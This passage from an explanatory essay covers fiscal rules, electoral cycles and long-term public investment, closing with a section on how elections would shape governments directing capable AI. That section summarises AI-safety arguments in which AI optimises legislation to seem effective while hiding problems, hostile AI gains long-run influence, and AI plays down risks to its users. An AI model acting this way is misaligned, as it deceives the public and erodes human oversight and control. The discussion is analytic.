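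Veronica Grembi and co-authors dealt with this problem in 2016 by studying what happened when the government released the smaller towns from the rule in 2001. Salaries differed at the cut-off both before and after that date, and only the rule changed. The exempt towns began to run significantly larger deficits.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of their study, covering 2004 to 2006, Forni and Bonfatti estimated that the pre-election rise was about 35% and that the rule reduced it by about two-thirds. Some municipalities also avoided the rule by moving investment into companies they owned. Small towns did this much less than large ones, so the study might overstate how well the rule would work in Milan or Naples.

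### Rules across countries

Gootjes and colleagues asked whether national rules have a similar effect, using data on 77 democracies from 1984 to 2015. They scored each country's fiscal rules from 0 to 5, giving up to one point each for how much of government the rules covered, their legal force, supporting procedures such as an independent fiscal body, enforcement, and flexibility in emergencies.

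In countries with weak fiscal rules or none, the budget balance, excluding interest payments, worsened around elections. Once the score for the strength of a country's rules reached about 2.5, the election effect was no longer detectable. The result also held outside the European Union, whose members have some of the strictest rules.

Researchers may fail to detect a cycle that exists, particularly when few countries have strong rules to study. In the basic analysis, the election effect was clear where rules scored low for strength and unclear where they scored high, but the estimated difference that rules made to the effect was not statistically significant overall. The comparison also does not show whether strong rules restrain governments or whether governments that are already cautious adopt them.

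Francesca Caselli and Julien Reynaud tried to answer that question for deficits in general, using data from 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. Countries often copy their neighbours, so they used rules in nearby countries to predict which countries would adopt one. A neighbour's new rule is unlikely to mean that a country's own voters have become more careful with money. With this method, having a rule was no longer associated with a smaller deficit unless the rule was well designed.

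James Alt and Shanna Rose found in 2007 that election cycles were smaller in American states that could not carry a deficit into the next year. Many states adopted limits on borrowing in the nineteenth century, after several had defaulted, so the caution of today's voters can't have produced those limits, though it may be why the states have kept them.

No outside authority can easily punish a national government the way Rome punished its towns. Even the euro area's rules lack independent enforcement, according to *Fiscal rules and fiscal outcomes in EMU*, a Dutch central bank study. A government can also appear to comply by reporting a false deficit, and a rule that limits the reported deficit gives it one more reason to do so. In 2009 Greece told the European Commission to expect a deficit of 3.7% of GDP. After an election that October, the new government raised the figure to 12.5%, and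 the final figure was above 15%.

### Do rules cut investment first?

A rule that stops a mayor from opening a new square before every election is useful, but it may also stop the town from replacing its water mains, because governments under budget pressure often cut investment first. Capital spending in the towns that Bonfatti and Forni studied fell from about €600 per person in 2005 to about €400 in 2012. The financial crisis explains some of the drop, and towns not subject to the rule were also cutting.

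A 2021 study by Martín Ardanaz and co-authors examined how public investment changed when governments in 75 countries cut their deficits. When governments with no fiscal rule, or with a rigid one, reduced their deficits by at least 2% of GDP, public investment fell by about 10% on average. Under flexible rules, such as those that protect investment or allow exceptions in a crisis, it did not fall detectably. Investment also fell where there was no rule, so fiscal rules are not the only possible cause of such cuts.

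An obvious remedy is to leave investment out of the limit. In Italy, local governments that gained permission to make more capital expenditure did spend more on infrastructure, though their debt also rose, according to *To what extent do fiscal spending rules affect budget composition?*

In March 2025 Germany loosened its "debt brake", a constitutional rule dating from 2009 that limits the federal government's deficit to 0.35% of GDP, after adjusting for the state of the economy. The reform created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate policy over 12 years, outside the limit. It also exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP and allowed the states to borrow a little. The outgoing parliament passed it after the February election, because opponents would have had enough seats in the new parliament to block a change to the constitution. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor,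 had campaigned as a defender of the brake.

Supporters of the exemption blamed the debt brake for Germany's worn-out bridges and railways. The brake can't be the only cause, since German municipalities were already investing too little to replace what was wearing out in the early 2000s, before it was adopted. The exemption also doesn't guarantee new investment, because a government can move a planned railway from the ordinary budget into the fund and spend the money saved on pensions or tax cuts. To prevent this, the law requires at least 10% of spending in the ordinary budget to go to investment. Even so, the German Council of Economic Experts warned in November 2025 that, under the government's plans, less than half of the fund's spending would be additional.

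Exempting investment also makes a rule less effective at limiting election cycles. In the Italian towns, capital spending was the part of the budget that rose before elections, so a rule that exempted it would have missed most of the problem. A narrower exemption, for maintenance or for projects that an independent body has judged worthwhile, would give a mayor less room to build for the campaign, but someone would have to decide which projects qualify.

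### Forecasters and open books

Governments can also satisfy a rule by making optimistic budget forecasts. In a 2011 paper, Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, budget balances turned out worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. This pattern suits incumbents because the larger shortfalls appear after the election.

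Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found that euro-area governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above the 3% limit, and kept predicting a quick recovery that did not arrive. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution produced the budget forecasts, though some of those countries may have been more honest to begin with. The Dutch government, for example, has relied on a respected forecasting bureau since the 1940s, and it's difficult to say whether the bureau made Dutch governments more honest or lasted because they already were.

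Fiscal rules may also make plans more realistic. Italian municipalities tend to announce more investment than they carry out, which allows a mayor to take credit for projects that never happen. Anna Laura Mancini and Pietro Tommasino compared plans with results in about 8,000 municipalities and found that limits on actual spending made the plans more reliable, according to *Fiscal rules and the reliability of public investment plans*, an article from SIEP, the Italian society for public economics. They attribute this to voters being able to see that, under a limit, money promised for one project is not available for another.

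An independent forecaster can still be wrong if the government withholds information. Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 so that the chancellor would no longer control the official forecasts. In March 2024, four months before a general election, the office published a forecast alongside a budget that cut payroll taxes. A review that October found that the Treasury had known of £9.5 billion in extra pressure on departments' spending and had not told the forecasters. They had no independent way to find out what was happening inside each department.

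A 1994 law in New Zealand requires the Treasury to publish its forecasts before every election. It followed the events of 1990, when a new government had been led to expect a small surplus but found a large deficit and a state-owned bank in trouble. Australia passed a similar law in 1998, after a new government discovered a deficit that its predecessor had not disclosed. The Australian law requires the heads of the Treasury and the finance department to publish a forecast in their own names within ten days of the formal start of a campaign.

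In Shi and Svensson's model, a giveaway wins over only voters who don't notice the borrowing that pays for it. A credible forecast a few weeks before polling day should therefore make giveaways less rewarding, provided that journalists and rival parties use it. This effect is difficult to show in either country, because each adopted the reports along with wider budget reforms and soon after an embarrassing surprise, when politicians were likely to be more careful anyway. The reports also reveal problems too late to prevent them, since the government has usually spent the money by then.

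### Putting pensions on a formula

Before 1975, American pensioners got a general rise in Social Security benefits only when Congress passed a law. Congress provided ten such increases between 1950 and 1974, counting a two-stage rise in 1974 once. Seven took effect in even-numbered years, which are congressional election years. That could easily be chance, since ten coin flips give seven or more heads about one time in six. The timing within the year is more suspicious, because four of the ten increases, in 1950, 1952, 1954 and 1972, took effect in September of an election year, so pensioners received the larger payments in early October. This may be partly because Congress often finishes its major laws in the second year of its term.

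Social Security benefits rose by 20% in 1972. The October payments came with a notice, reproduced in Tufte's book, telling nearly 25 million people that Richard Nixon had signed the increase into law. The higher payroll taxes that helped pay for it began in January 1973, after Nixon had won re-election.

The same law made benefits rise automatically with prices. Nixon had proposed indexation in 1969, and many Republicans supported it because they thought a Democratic Congress was winning votes by raising benefits faster than inflation. They wanted to stop Democrats from taking credit for increases as well as to govern carefully.

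US Social Security benefits first rose automatically in July 1975. Since then, the size of the annual increase has depended on inflation, and its date has been the same in election years as in other years. In 1983 Congress moved the date to January to save money, so pensioners now receive the increase about two months after a November election. Indexation almost certainly ended the election-year timing of increases, because the comparison is between the same programme before and after the change, and politicians had shown no sign of giving up the habit.

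An automatic increase also seems less likely to win votes for the incumbent. In July 1980 benefits rose by 14.3%, four months before a presidential election, and Jimmy Carter lost heavily. The inflation that produced the increase no doubt hurt him more than the increase helped. But pensioners also had little reason to thank him for an increase that would have happened under any president. Voters in Mexico similarly did not reward the incumbent party for programmes that followed fixed rules.

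A formula also repeats any error in its design automatically. The 1972 Social Security formula counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired, once through their rising wages and again through the percentages that turned wages into a pension. Their future benefits were set to grow far faster than Congress had intended, so Congress corrected the formula in 1977.

Politicians can also add to what the Social Security formula provides. When prices fell and the formula gave no increase for 2010, Barack Obama asked Congress to send pensioners $250 each, but Congress did not agree. In July 2025, Congress passed a tax deduction for people aged 65 or over without changing the formula.

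## Cases of long-term investment by elected governments

Fiscal rules and independent central banks can restrain a government before an election, but they can't make it invest in the distant future. Some elected governments have made such investments anyway. In *The Politics of When*, Jacobs (2008) points out that models like Nordhaus's cannot explain this, because a politician in such a model would never impose a burden today for a gain that comes after the vote.

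### Jacobs's three conditions

In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) uses the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to work out when governments make long-term investments. In *Governing for the Future*, Boston (2014) summarises the answer as three conditions.

To invest for the long term, an elected government needs electoral safety, meaning some protection from voters' anger, such as a divided opposition or a crisis that makes the sacrifice easy to justify. It also needs an expected long-term gain, which requires political leaders to broadly agree that the policy will work and that their successors are unlikely to spend the money on something else.

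The third is the capacity to impose costs, which depends on organised groups such as employers' federations and trade unions. These groups look further ahead than most voters and will accept a loss now to avoid a larger one later. But they would rather make somebody else pay, so employers who fear rising pension costs would prefer to cut future pensions, while unions would prefer to tax the rich. Jacobs calls this "delayed redistribution", and argues that groups accept a real investment only when they cannot shift the burden. In his account, vetoes can help because they stop each side from shifting the burden to the other, although political scientists usually expect painful reforms to be harder where many people can block them.

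### Canada's pension fund

In the mid-1990s, Canadian workers and their employers together paid 5.6% of covered earnings into the Canada Pension Plan, the main public earnings-related pension. The plan's actuaries projected that the rate would have to reach 14.2% by 2030 because the population was ageing. The plan was in no danger of running out of money soon, so the government could have left the problem to a successor.

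Changing the plan required the agreement of the provinces, and Ontario and Quebec each had an effective veto. Ontario's conservative government had close ties to business and wanted to cut benefits and cap the rate at 10%. Quebec's government had ties to the unions, rejected most cuts and wanted to raise the rate over time. Neither could impose its proposal, and both would have been worse off if nothing changed.

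The reform, which took effect in 1998, nearly doubled the contribution rate to 9.9% within six years and trimmed benefits slightly. An employee with C$30,000 of covered earnings eventually paid about C$645 more a year, as did the employer. The plan invested the surplus to help pay later pensions. The governing Liberals had the electoral safety that Jacobs's theory requires, because two parties were splitting the right-wing vote. They won again in 2000, while the rate was still rising.

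The fund held C$866.2 billion at the end of September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CPP Investments posts 0.5% loss for Q2, weighed down by fixed-income losses* (2026). Part of that belongs to an expansion of the plan that began in 2019, and the rest belongs to the original plan, which the 1998 reform rescued. In OSFI's *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report* (2026), the chief actuary projects that the original plan's pensions will cost about 11.0% of covered earnings in 2050 and 13.9% in 2100. Contributors would have to pay those rates if there were no fund, but with it they can pay 9.5% throughout.

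In April 2026, Canada's finance ministers unanimously agreed to lower the contribution rate from 9.9% to 9.5%, and the federal government cited the high cost of living, according to Daily Hive's *Canadian paycheques to increase as feds cut contribution rate for major benefit* (2026). The act that made the cut law in June also suspended the federal fuel tax for the summer (Department of Finance Canada, *Legislation passes to implement measures from the Spring Economic Update 2026*, 2026). From January 2027, an employee earning C$60,000 will save about C$113 a year. OSFI projects that the fund will be 8% smaller in 2050, and 30% smaller in 2100, than it would have been at the old rate.

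The actuary puts the lowest sustainable rate at about 9.2%, so workers had been paying more than the plan needed, although the cut could look like the raid that worries sceptical voters. It reduces the safety margin from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.3. The cut also doesn't fit the electoral calendar, since the next federal election isn't due until 2029. In *The politics of automatic stabilization*, Weaver (2011) studied automatic pension adjustments in Canada, Sweden and Germany, and argues that governments tend to weaken them when the losses are large and an election is near. The adjustments last best where the parties that adopted them keep cooperating. Canada's ministers have at least continued to change the plan together.

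### American tax rises and British cuts

The United States made similar investments in Social Security in 1977 and 1983. In 1977 Jimmy Carter wanted to use general tax revenue, but business groups and their allies in Congress objected. Unions and pensioners' groups could block benefit cuts, so Congress raised payroll taxes sharply instead. It was the largest peacetime tax increase in the country's history at the time. In 1983 Ronald Reagan and the Democrats similarly blocked each other's plans, and they settled on tax rises and benefit cuts that cost people more than half a percent of GDP a year through 1989.

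Margaret Thatcher's government had a huge majority and a divided opposition in 1986, so it was electorally much safer than either president. It invested very little and instead cut the pensions of people who would retire decades later, which would roughly halve public spending on earnings-related pensions by 2033. Its one real investment, a scheme for private pensions, would cost about £1 billion over five years and eventually save contributors 0.1 percentage points of payroll tax. Jacobs concludes that electoral safety gives a government room to act but does not determine what it does. Thatcher could put the burden on future pensioners because nobody who spoke for them had a veto.

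The American cases also show that long-range projections can be unreliable. The 1977 law was supposed to keep the programme's finances in balance for 50 years, but the programme was close to insolvency again by 1982 because the economy did worse than expected. Congress expected the 1983 law to last until 2060, but the programme's trustees now expect its retirement fund to run out in the early 2030s. So governments can meet Jacobs's second condition by believing in a gain that turns out to be much smaller.

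It is also unclear whether the American surpluses were an investment at all. Social Security lent them to the federal government, which was running deficits, and economists disagree about whether the country saved more as a result. Canada gave its surplus to a separate board that buys shares, bonds and property around the world, so a finance minister can't spend it simply by borrowing it.

### Norway's oil

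Norway's parliament created a fund for the state's oil and gas revenue in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. Under a rule that parliament adopted in 2001, the government may spend only the fund's expected real return over time. The rule set this return at 4% a year, and the government lowered the figure to 3% in 2017. By the end of 2025 the fund was worth more than 20 trillion kroner, or over 3.5 million kroner for each Norwegian.

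The rule is a political agreement rather than a law with penalties, and it lets governments spend more in a recession. The temptation to break it is considerable. The permitted amount is 3 percent of 20 trillion kroner, or 600 billion a year. If a government spent another 200 billion before an election, that amount would fall by only 6 billion a year afterward, which few voters would notice.

Governments have nevertheless broadly kept to the rule. The Labour government that introduced it lost office a few months later, with the party's worst result since the 1920s, but its successors kept it. The Progress Party had campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, but it held the finance ministry when the government cut the rate to 3%.

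Norway is a less demanding case than Canada because its politicians never had to raise taxes for the fund. They only had to save part of a windfall, and as the fund grew they could spend more each year without breaking the rule. Even so, elected governments with plenty of oil don't always keep saving. The Canadian province of Alberta set up an oil fund in 1976 but stopped its regular deposits in 1987.

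### Why Congress does so little about future harms

One of the people Boston interviewed in Washington remarked, "In America, long-term planning is next week's lunch". Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Legislating for the Future* that the US Congress will tend to pass too few laws against future harms, and use financial crises as their main example.

A rule that makes banks safer costs a few large firms money immediately, and those firms can afford lobbyists. Everybody benefits years later, when a crisis doesn't happen, but members of Congress can't easily claim credit for that. Most members lack expertise in finance, and party leaders avoid subjects that split their party. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a united minority can stop them.

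Congress does act after disasters. It passed major securities laws in 1933 and 1934, after the Wall Street crash, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the global financial crisis. Despite an unusually large Democratic majority, Dodd-Frank passed the Senate by only 60 votes to 39, and one more defection would have defeated it. The act tightened supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, after midsized banks lobbied for a change, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had backed the change, failed in 2023, partly because of weak oversight and thin capital.

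Gould and Van Loo advise Congress to assume, when it writes a law, that later Congresses will do too little. The law might tighten automatically as conditions change, or set minimum standards that regulators can raise but not lower. Critics such as the legal scholar Roberta Romano think that laws passed in a crisis are already too hasty and often fit the problem poorly. Gould and Van Loo accept that overregulation is harmful but consider it less likely.

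This seems to contradict Jacobs, since the American system's many vetoes helped Congress invest in pensions but hinder it in finance. The difference is probably that nobody with a veto could accept the status quo on pensions, because employers and unions both stood to lose if Social Security ran out of money. Banks are comfortable without new rules, and the people a future crisis would hurt have no organisation to bargain for them. Many problems that will mainly harm people not yet born resemble banking more than pensions.

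Elections are also only part of Gould and Van Loo's explanation. Lobbying and the 60-vote requirement would still obstruct such laws if senators served for life.

*Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, a comparison of rich democracies, argues that proportional voting makes politicians safer from electoral defeat and so more able to impose costs on voters. It argues that regular bargaining between industry and the state also helps governments make long-term policy, because they can compensate firms that would otherwise fight it, and that each institution works better when a country has both.

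### Offices that speak for the future

Several countries have given someone the job of representing later generations, in the hope of supplying the missing lobby.

| Body | Main powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | Advises and reviews public bodies, which must respond publicly to recommendations | In place since 2016 |
| Committee for the Future, Finland | Prepares parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |
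| Commission for Future Generations, Israel | Could examine bills, demand information and ask for time to comment | No commissioner after 2006; parliament abolished it in 2010 |
| Commissioner for Future Generations, Hungary | Could investigate complaints, comment on bills and intervene in court | A deputy to the general ombudsman since 2012 |

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires ministers, councils and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can't overrule them. The Act's supporters most often cite First Minister Mark Drakeford's 2019 decision to reject a new motorway around Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion. A planning inspector had recommended the motorway, and the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed it. But Drakeford gave the cost and the damage to wetlands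 as his reasons, and might have reached the same decision without the Act.

The Auditor General for Wales found in 2020 that public bodies were applying the Act unevenly, and in 2025 that it was not producing the intended change across the whole system. The courts have not made up for the commissioner's lack of power. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, partly because the Act's wording was so general.

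Finland's committee has 17 members of parliament. The government must present a report on the future once each parliamentary term, and the committee's main task is to respond to it. The committee also chooses some of its own subjects, such as new technology, but ordinary bills go to other committees. Political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, who studied the committee in 2020, found only a weak link between its work and law-making. The committee may well have changed how some politicians think, but it is hard to name a decision it reversed.

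The Israeli commission was part of parliament itself, and its only commissioner was a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. It had no formal veto, but it could hold up a bill by using its right to ask for time to prepare an opinion. Such a delay is a serious threat when a government must pass its budget by a deadline. Some members of parliament complained that the commission cost too much and interfered with their work, and Shoham was not replaced when his term ended.

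Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 and dealt mostly with the environment. In one well-known dispute, he objected to a straw-burning power station planned for Szerencs, in the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. The plant was never built, though local opponents were also fighting it in court. Under the constitution that took effect in 2012, the commissioner's office lost its independence and became part of the general ombudsman's office.

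Politicians abolished or reduced only the two offices that could most easily obstruct a government. This is consistent with politicians tolerating such bodies only while they are harmless, but four cases are too few to establish it. Hungary's government was also weakening other checks on its power at the time, so it may not have been targeting this office in particular.

International bodies have so far produced mainly statements and plans. In September 2024, members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding, and agreed to review progress in 2028. The European Commission that took office that December was the first to have a commissioner for "intergenerational fairness", Glenn Micallef, who is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. The Commission planned a strategy on the subject for 2026. Neither initiative gives anyone the power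 to stop or delay a law on behalf of later generations.

### Citizens' assemblies and imaginary descendants

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely at random, who hear evidence on a question and make recommendations. Its members don't stand for election, so they can recommend an unpopular tax without being voted out.

When Ireland's Citizens' Assembly considered climate change in 2017, 80% of its members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon. Parliament later set the carbon tax to rise every year from €20 a tonne in 2019 to €100 in 2030. The assembly probably made this easier by showing politicians that ordinary people could accept the cost. European climate targets and a parliamentary committee's work on the recommendations also influenced the decision.

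France's climate assembly had less success. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. Informed citizens in an assembly may accept sacrifices now for later benefits, but the politicians who make the final decision must answer to all the other voters.

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed "Future Design", in which some participants speak as if they belonged to a later generation. Yoshio Kamijo and co-authors tested the idea in a laboratory in 2017. Groups of three could take a larger sum of money and leave less for the groups after them, or take a smaller sum and leave the later groups no worse off. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller sum. When one of the three had to represent the later groups, 60% did.

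In Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, some residents planned real policies for the town as it is now, while others planned as if they were living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated, and more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the group speaking for 2060.

The laboratory effect is large for such a simple change. But people may defend the future simply because a researcher asked them to, and both settings involved small groups talking face to face. Nobody has shown that the method would still work in an election in which a rival promises lower bills.

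### What successful cases can show

Writers on long-term policy choose Canada and Norway because their policies succeeded. If a researcher studied only successes and found that all of them had a divided opposition, that would reveal very little, because many failures might have had one too, as Thatcher's government did.

Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* deals with this better than most studies because it also covers governments that invested little. The comparison of Britain with Canada is useful for the same reason. Both governments were fairly safe electorally, but only one could shift the cost to people who had no veto.

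The conditions for counting a government as safe are still rather loose, so almost any government that invested could qualify on some ground. Carter and Reagan both had unimpressive poll ratings, but Jacobs counts them as protected because a funding crisis gave them an excuse for painful measures. In Canada, which had no crisis, the protection came from a divided opposition. In a stricter test, researchers would rate each government's safety before they knew what it went on to do.

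Pensions may also be an unusually easy subject for long-term policy. They have three advantages that pandemic prevention lacks: actuaries can estimate the costs, most of the people who pay will later collect, and large organisations defend both sides.

### The objection to insulating policy from voters

If electoral safety helps governments to invest, protecting politicians from voters would be one way to get more investment. According to FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainability, Boston's later work lists insulation from short-term political pressure as one of several possible strategies. FDSD adds that Britain might make more use of the House of Lords, whose members never face an election.

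The democratic objection is that voters would lose control over decisions they pay for. Unborn people can't tell a commissioner what they want, so the commissioner has to guess, and may mistake personal opinions for their interests. People who are poor today might have to pay for a project meant for 2080, even though their descendants will probably be richer than they are. A government that doesn't have to fear voters can also use its freedom badly.

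One reply is that people already can hardly consent to everything that affects them. People in 2080, for example, will have no say in the debts and pollution that today's voters leave them. Elected parliaments created all four national bodies described here and can take away their powers, as Israel's parliament did. Powers to advise, obtain information or impose a short delay leave the final decision with people voters can remove.

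That reply works for an office that can only advise or delay. It is much weaker for a body that could veto a budget, and weaker still for a plan to make elections less competitive.

Insulation can also protect voters from politicians. Canada's pension fund gives voters the same sort of assurance as the trust funds in Jacobs and Matthews's experiments. Governments can still change the contribution rate, as they did in 2026, but they must agree to the change openly, and the chief actuary must publish how it will affect the fund.

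## Whether governments directing capable AI would face the same selection

If elections reward results that arrive before the vote, an elected government will tend to use obedient AI to produce more such results. Making the AI more obedient doesn't change who wins office or what they must do to keep it. On this argument, selection among those who direct AI would still shape what governments do even if engineers had solved every technical problem in AI safety.

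The argument can be no stronger than its evidence, which comes from elections without AI and is much better on incentives than on selection. Applying that evidence to governments that direct highly capable AI is mostly inference, because no government has yet relied on such AI for long enough to leave a clear pattern in budget or election data.

### Goals that are easy to measure

One source of the argument is *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to pursue by trial and error from goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder to do this way, because nobody can measure the results within a few weeks. Machine learning consists largely of trying many things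 and doing more of what works, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between the two. A police force might get better at reducing complaints than at preventing crime. Legislation might be "optimized to seem like it is addressing real problems", and eventually it would do so by making the problems harder for people to perceive.

Christiano was describing a world in which researchers have failed to make AI try to do what its operators want. People there give AI measurable targets because they can't specify what they really care about, and the targets gradually diverge from it. Obedient AI would avoid much of that failure. But a minister who wants to be re-elected can easily specify that goal, since anyone can count votes. The minister's goal may still differ from what the public needs, and making AI obedient would not change that. This point goes beyond Christiano's argument.

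In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considered whether people with aligned AI could match any strategy that a hostile AI might use to gain long-run influence. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and so will do worse than an AI that plans for what the user would ultimately want. Christiano answered that by short-term preferences he meant something closer to asking the AI to gather resources that the user could later put to any purpose, while leaving the user in control, than to orders such as "start a car company". He also meant the preferences the user would have on reflection. But he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to spoil it.

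Reflection would help a careless minister more than one who has already thought hard about pensions in 2060 and concluded that losing the November election would leave pension policy to a worse party.

Selection can also favour patience. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on gaining future influence, while everyone else spends a tenth of theirs on it. In this simplified version of an example from Christiano, the group ends up with about 9% of the influence. He also suggests that an exclusive focus on short-term metrics is the sort of problem that can fix itself over the very long run. Patient groups may therefore gain influence over decades, but a government that faces the voters every four years can lose office long before then.

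### States that need their citizens less

AI might also weaken elections themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and run the administration. If AI did most of this work, a state could get most of its revenue by taxing AI profits. It would then lose less by ignoring its citizens, much like some oil-rich governments that can fund themselves without taxing anyone. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law means.

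A government in that position would have less reason to cut taxes just before a vote, but it would not necessarily plan further ahead. Thatcher's electorally safe government invested little in pensions, and Chinese officials pursue visible results without competitive elections. The oil comparison is not entirely gloomy, because Norway has plenty of oil and has kept both its elections and its fund. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their labour, so its example can't show what would happen in a state that needed neither their taxes nor their labour.

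*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does what its principals want, the people who own the capital and hold formal power over the state should keep their position. The more likely danger is that power ends up with a few business executives, investors and officials. Elections would then matter less relative to how those people gain and keep their positions. For example, an executive who must satisfy investors every quarter could have a shorter time horizon than a president.

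### Would people notice and correct course?

One objection to the worry about measurable goals is that people did not give up on love or justice when early computers could only do arithmetic. People often try a new method on everything, notice where it gives absurd answers and stop using it there. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which made a large class of optimisation problems practical to solve. He later used it to plan his diet, for example, and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

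But Dantzig could see that the vinegar diet was absurd before he tried it, and he would have been the one drinking the vinegar. A finance minister who asks for the budget that wins the most votes might get one that looks sensible but helps the minister at the election and leaves other people to pay later. The objection is stronger where politicians themselves dislike the results, as many Republicans did before increases in American pensions became automatic.

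In the comments on Christiano's essay, Tobias Baumann pointed out that organisations already chase what is easy to measure and that generally intelligent systems should be able to pursue other goals too, so the problem might get better or worse. Christiano agreed that AI need not favour measurable goals, but he thought that favouring them was the most likely way for things to go wrong. Carl Shulman expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to reverse manipulation such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. Rohin Shah thought AI would probably strengthen human reasoning as it grew more capable.

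*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that truthful AI could warn political leaders that they were heading for catastrophe, and that they would have time to respond because the trouble would build up slowly. Only a few countries and companies would have to cooperate, and AI could help them do it. The essay also makes the best case it can for the opposite view. People might become increasingly "short termist" and claim not to care what happens in 20 years, because this justified what they were already doing. They would choose AI that played down the risks, companies would supply it, and warnings from more truthful systems would look like attacks from the other side.

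Warning leaders would help only if they didn't know which policies were needed. Juncker complained that leaders know what to do but expect to lose elections if they do it. A truthful adviser might make a minister more uncomfortable without reducing the electoral risk. Giving voters advice they trust would do more, because it could change what they reward. For example, if the AI that millions of people use showed them total growth over a president's term, they might stop judging the term by its end, as participants in Healy and Lenz's experiments did when shown the total. But each party would presumably encourage its supporters to ask the AI a different question.

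### Cheaper results that voters can see

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If this gap persists, the cost to governments of producing measurable results will fall faster than the cost of producing results that are hard to measure. An agency could answer benefit claims faster, which it can check every day, but learn much less about whether the benefit improves children's lives. However, some verifiable results, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check, are not visible to voters in a way that would help a politician win re-election.

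Mani and Mukand's model gives some idea of how this would affect incentives. In the earlier example, one more unit of resources improved a government's reputation four times as much if it went to famine prevention rather than nutrition. If AI doubled what each unit achieved against famine and did nothing for nutrition, that advantage would rise to eight to one. But AI could also make the nutrition figures more reliable, perhaps by combining clinic records with household surveys. If they became as clear a guide to the government's ability as the famine figures, voters would give each result a third of the weight, instead of 44% for famine and 11% for nutrition. Famine prevention's advantage would then be only two to one, even with the doubling.

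AI could strengthen the bias towards visible results if it improved the results voters already see, or weaken it if it improved the measurement of those they don't. An incumbent has more reason to pay for better visible results, since opponents could use a reliable figure on malnutrition or decaying water mains against the incumbent. Statistics offices and auditors would therefore be more likely to buy AI for measurement. This is an inference from a simple model, and a mayor who cared about the mains could use the savings from cheaper services to replace them.

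Capable AI could also revive the original political business cycle by supplying some of the precise knowledge that Friedman thought the authorities lacked. But firms and trade unions could use AI forecasts in their wage negotiations, which would make surprise inflation harder to arrange. A tax cut or a pension increase would be easier to time, because it doesn't require fooling anyone about prices.

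### Moving a benefit across an election

The flood barrier from the discussion of Nordhaus's model cost 1 in year 3 and returned 3 in year 6, and forgetful voters gave the mayor a score of about −0.27 for it at the end of year 4. Suppose AI speeds up the design and construction so that the payoff of 3 comes in year 4. That year carries 53% of the weight, so the benefit adds 1.60 and the score rises to +1.33. The same voters' short memories now help the barrier, which would score only +0.50 if they weighed all four years equally.

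A smaller improvement could make matters worse for the mayor:

| When the payoff of 3 arrives | Score at the first election (end of year 4) | Score at the second election (end of year 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | −0.27 | +0.40 |
| Year 5 | −0.27 | +0.20 |
| Year 4 | +1.33 | 0 |

Bringing the benefit forward to year 5 doesn't help the mayor at the first election, and it halves the credit at the second because voters have had another year to forget. The town would be better off with the earlier barrier, but the mayor would have less reason to build it. Finishing a project faster improves the incentive mainly when the benefit then arrives before an election instead of after it.

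AI might also make handouts more effective. A handout worth 1 in year 4 added 0.53 to the mayor's score. If better targeting raised its value to 2.5, it would add 1.33. The accelerated barrier would win votes for the first time, but the handout would add just as much to the mayor's score.

Some benefits will still arrive only after the election, however capable AI becomes. Contributors to a pension fund have to grow old before they can draw on it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and the same is likely to apply to public works. An AI could finish the drawings for a barrier in a week, but the town would still have to buy the land, hear objections and pour the concrete.

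A credible forecast could help even if the benefit came no sooner. Suppose that at the end of year 4 voters give the mayor some fraction of the 1.60 they would give for a barrier already protecting them. One sixth would be enough to cancel the cost, and more than half would beat the original handout. These thresholds are lower than the usual complaint about voters might suggest, but no study has measured what fraction voters would give.

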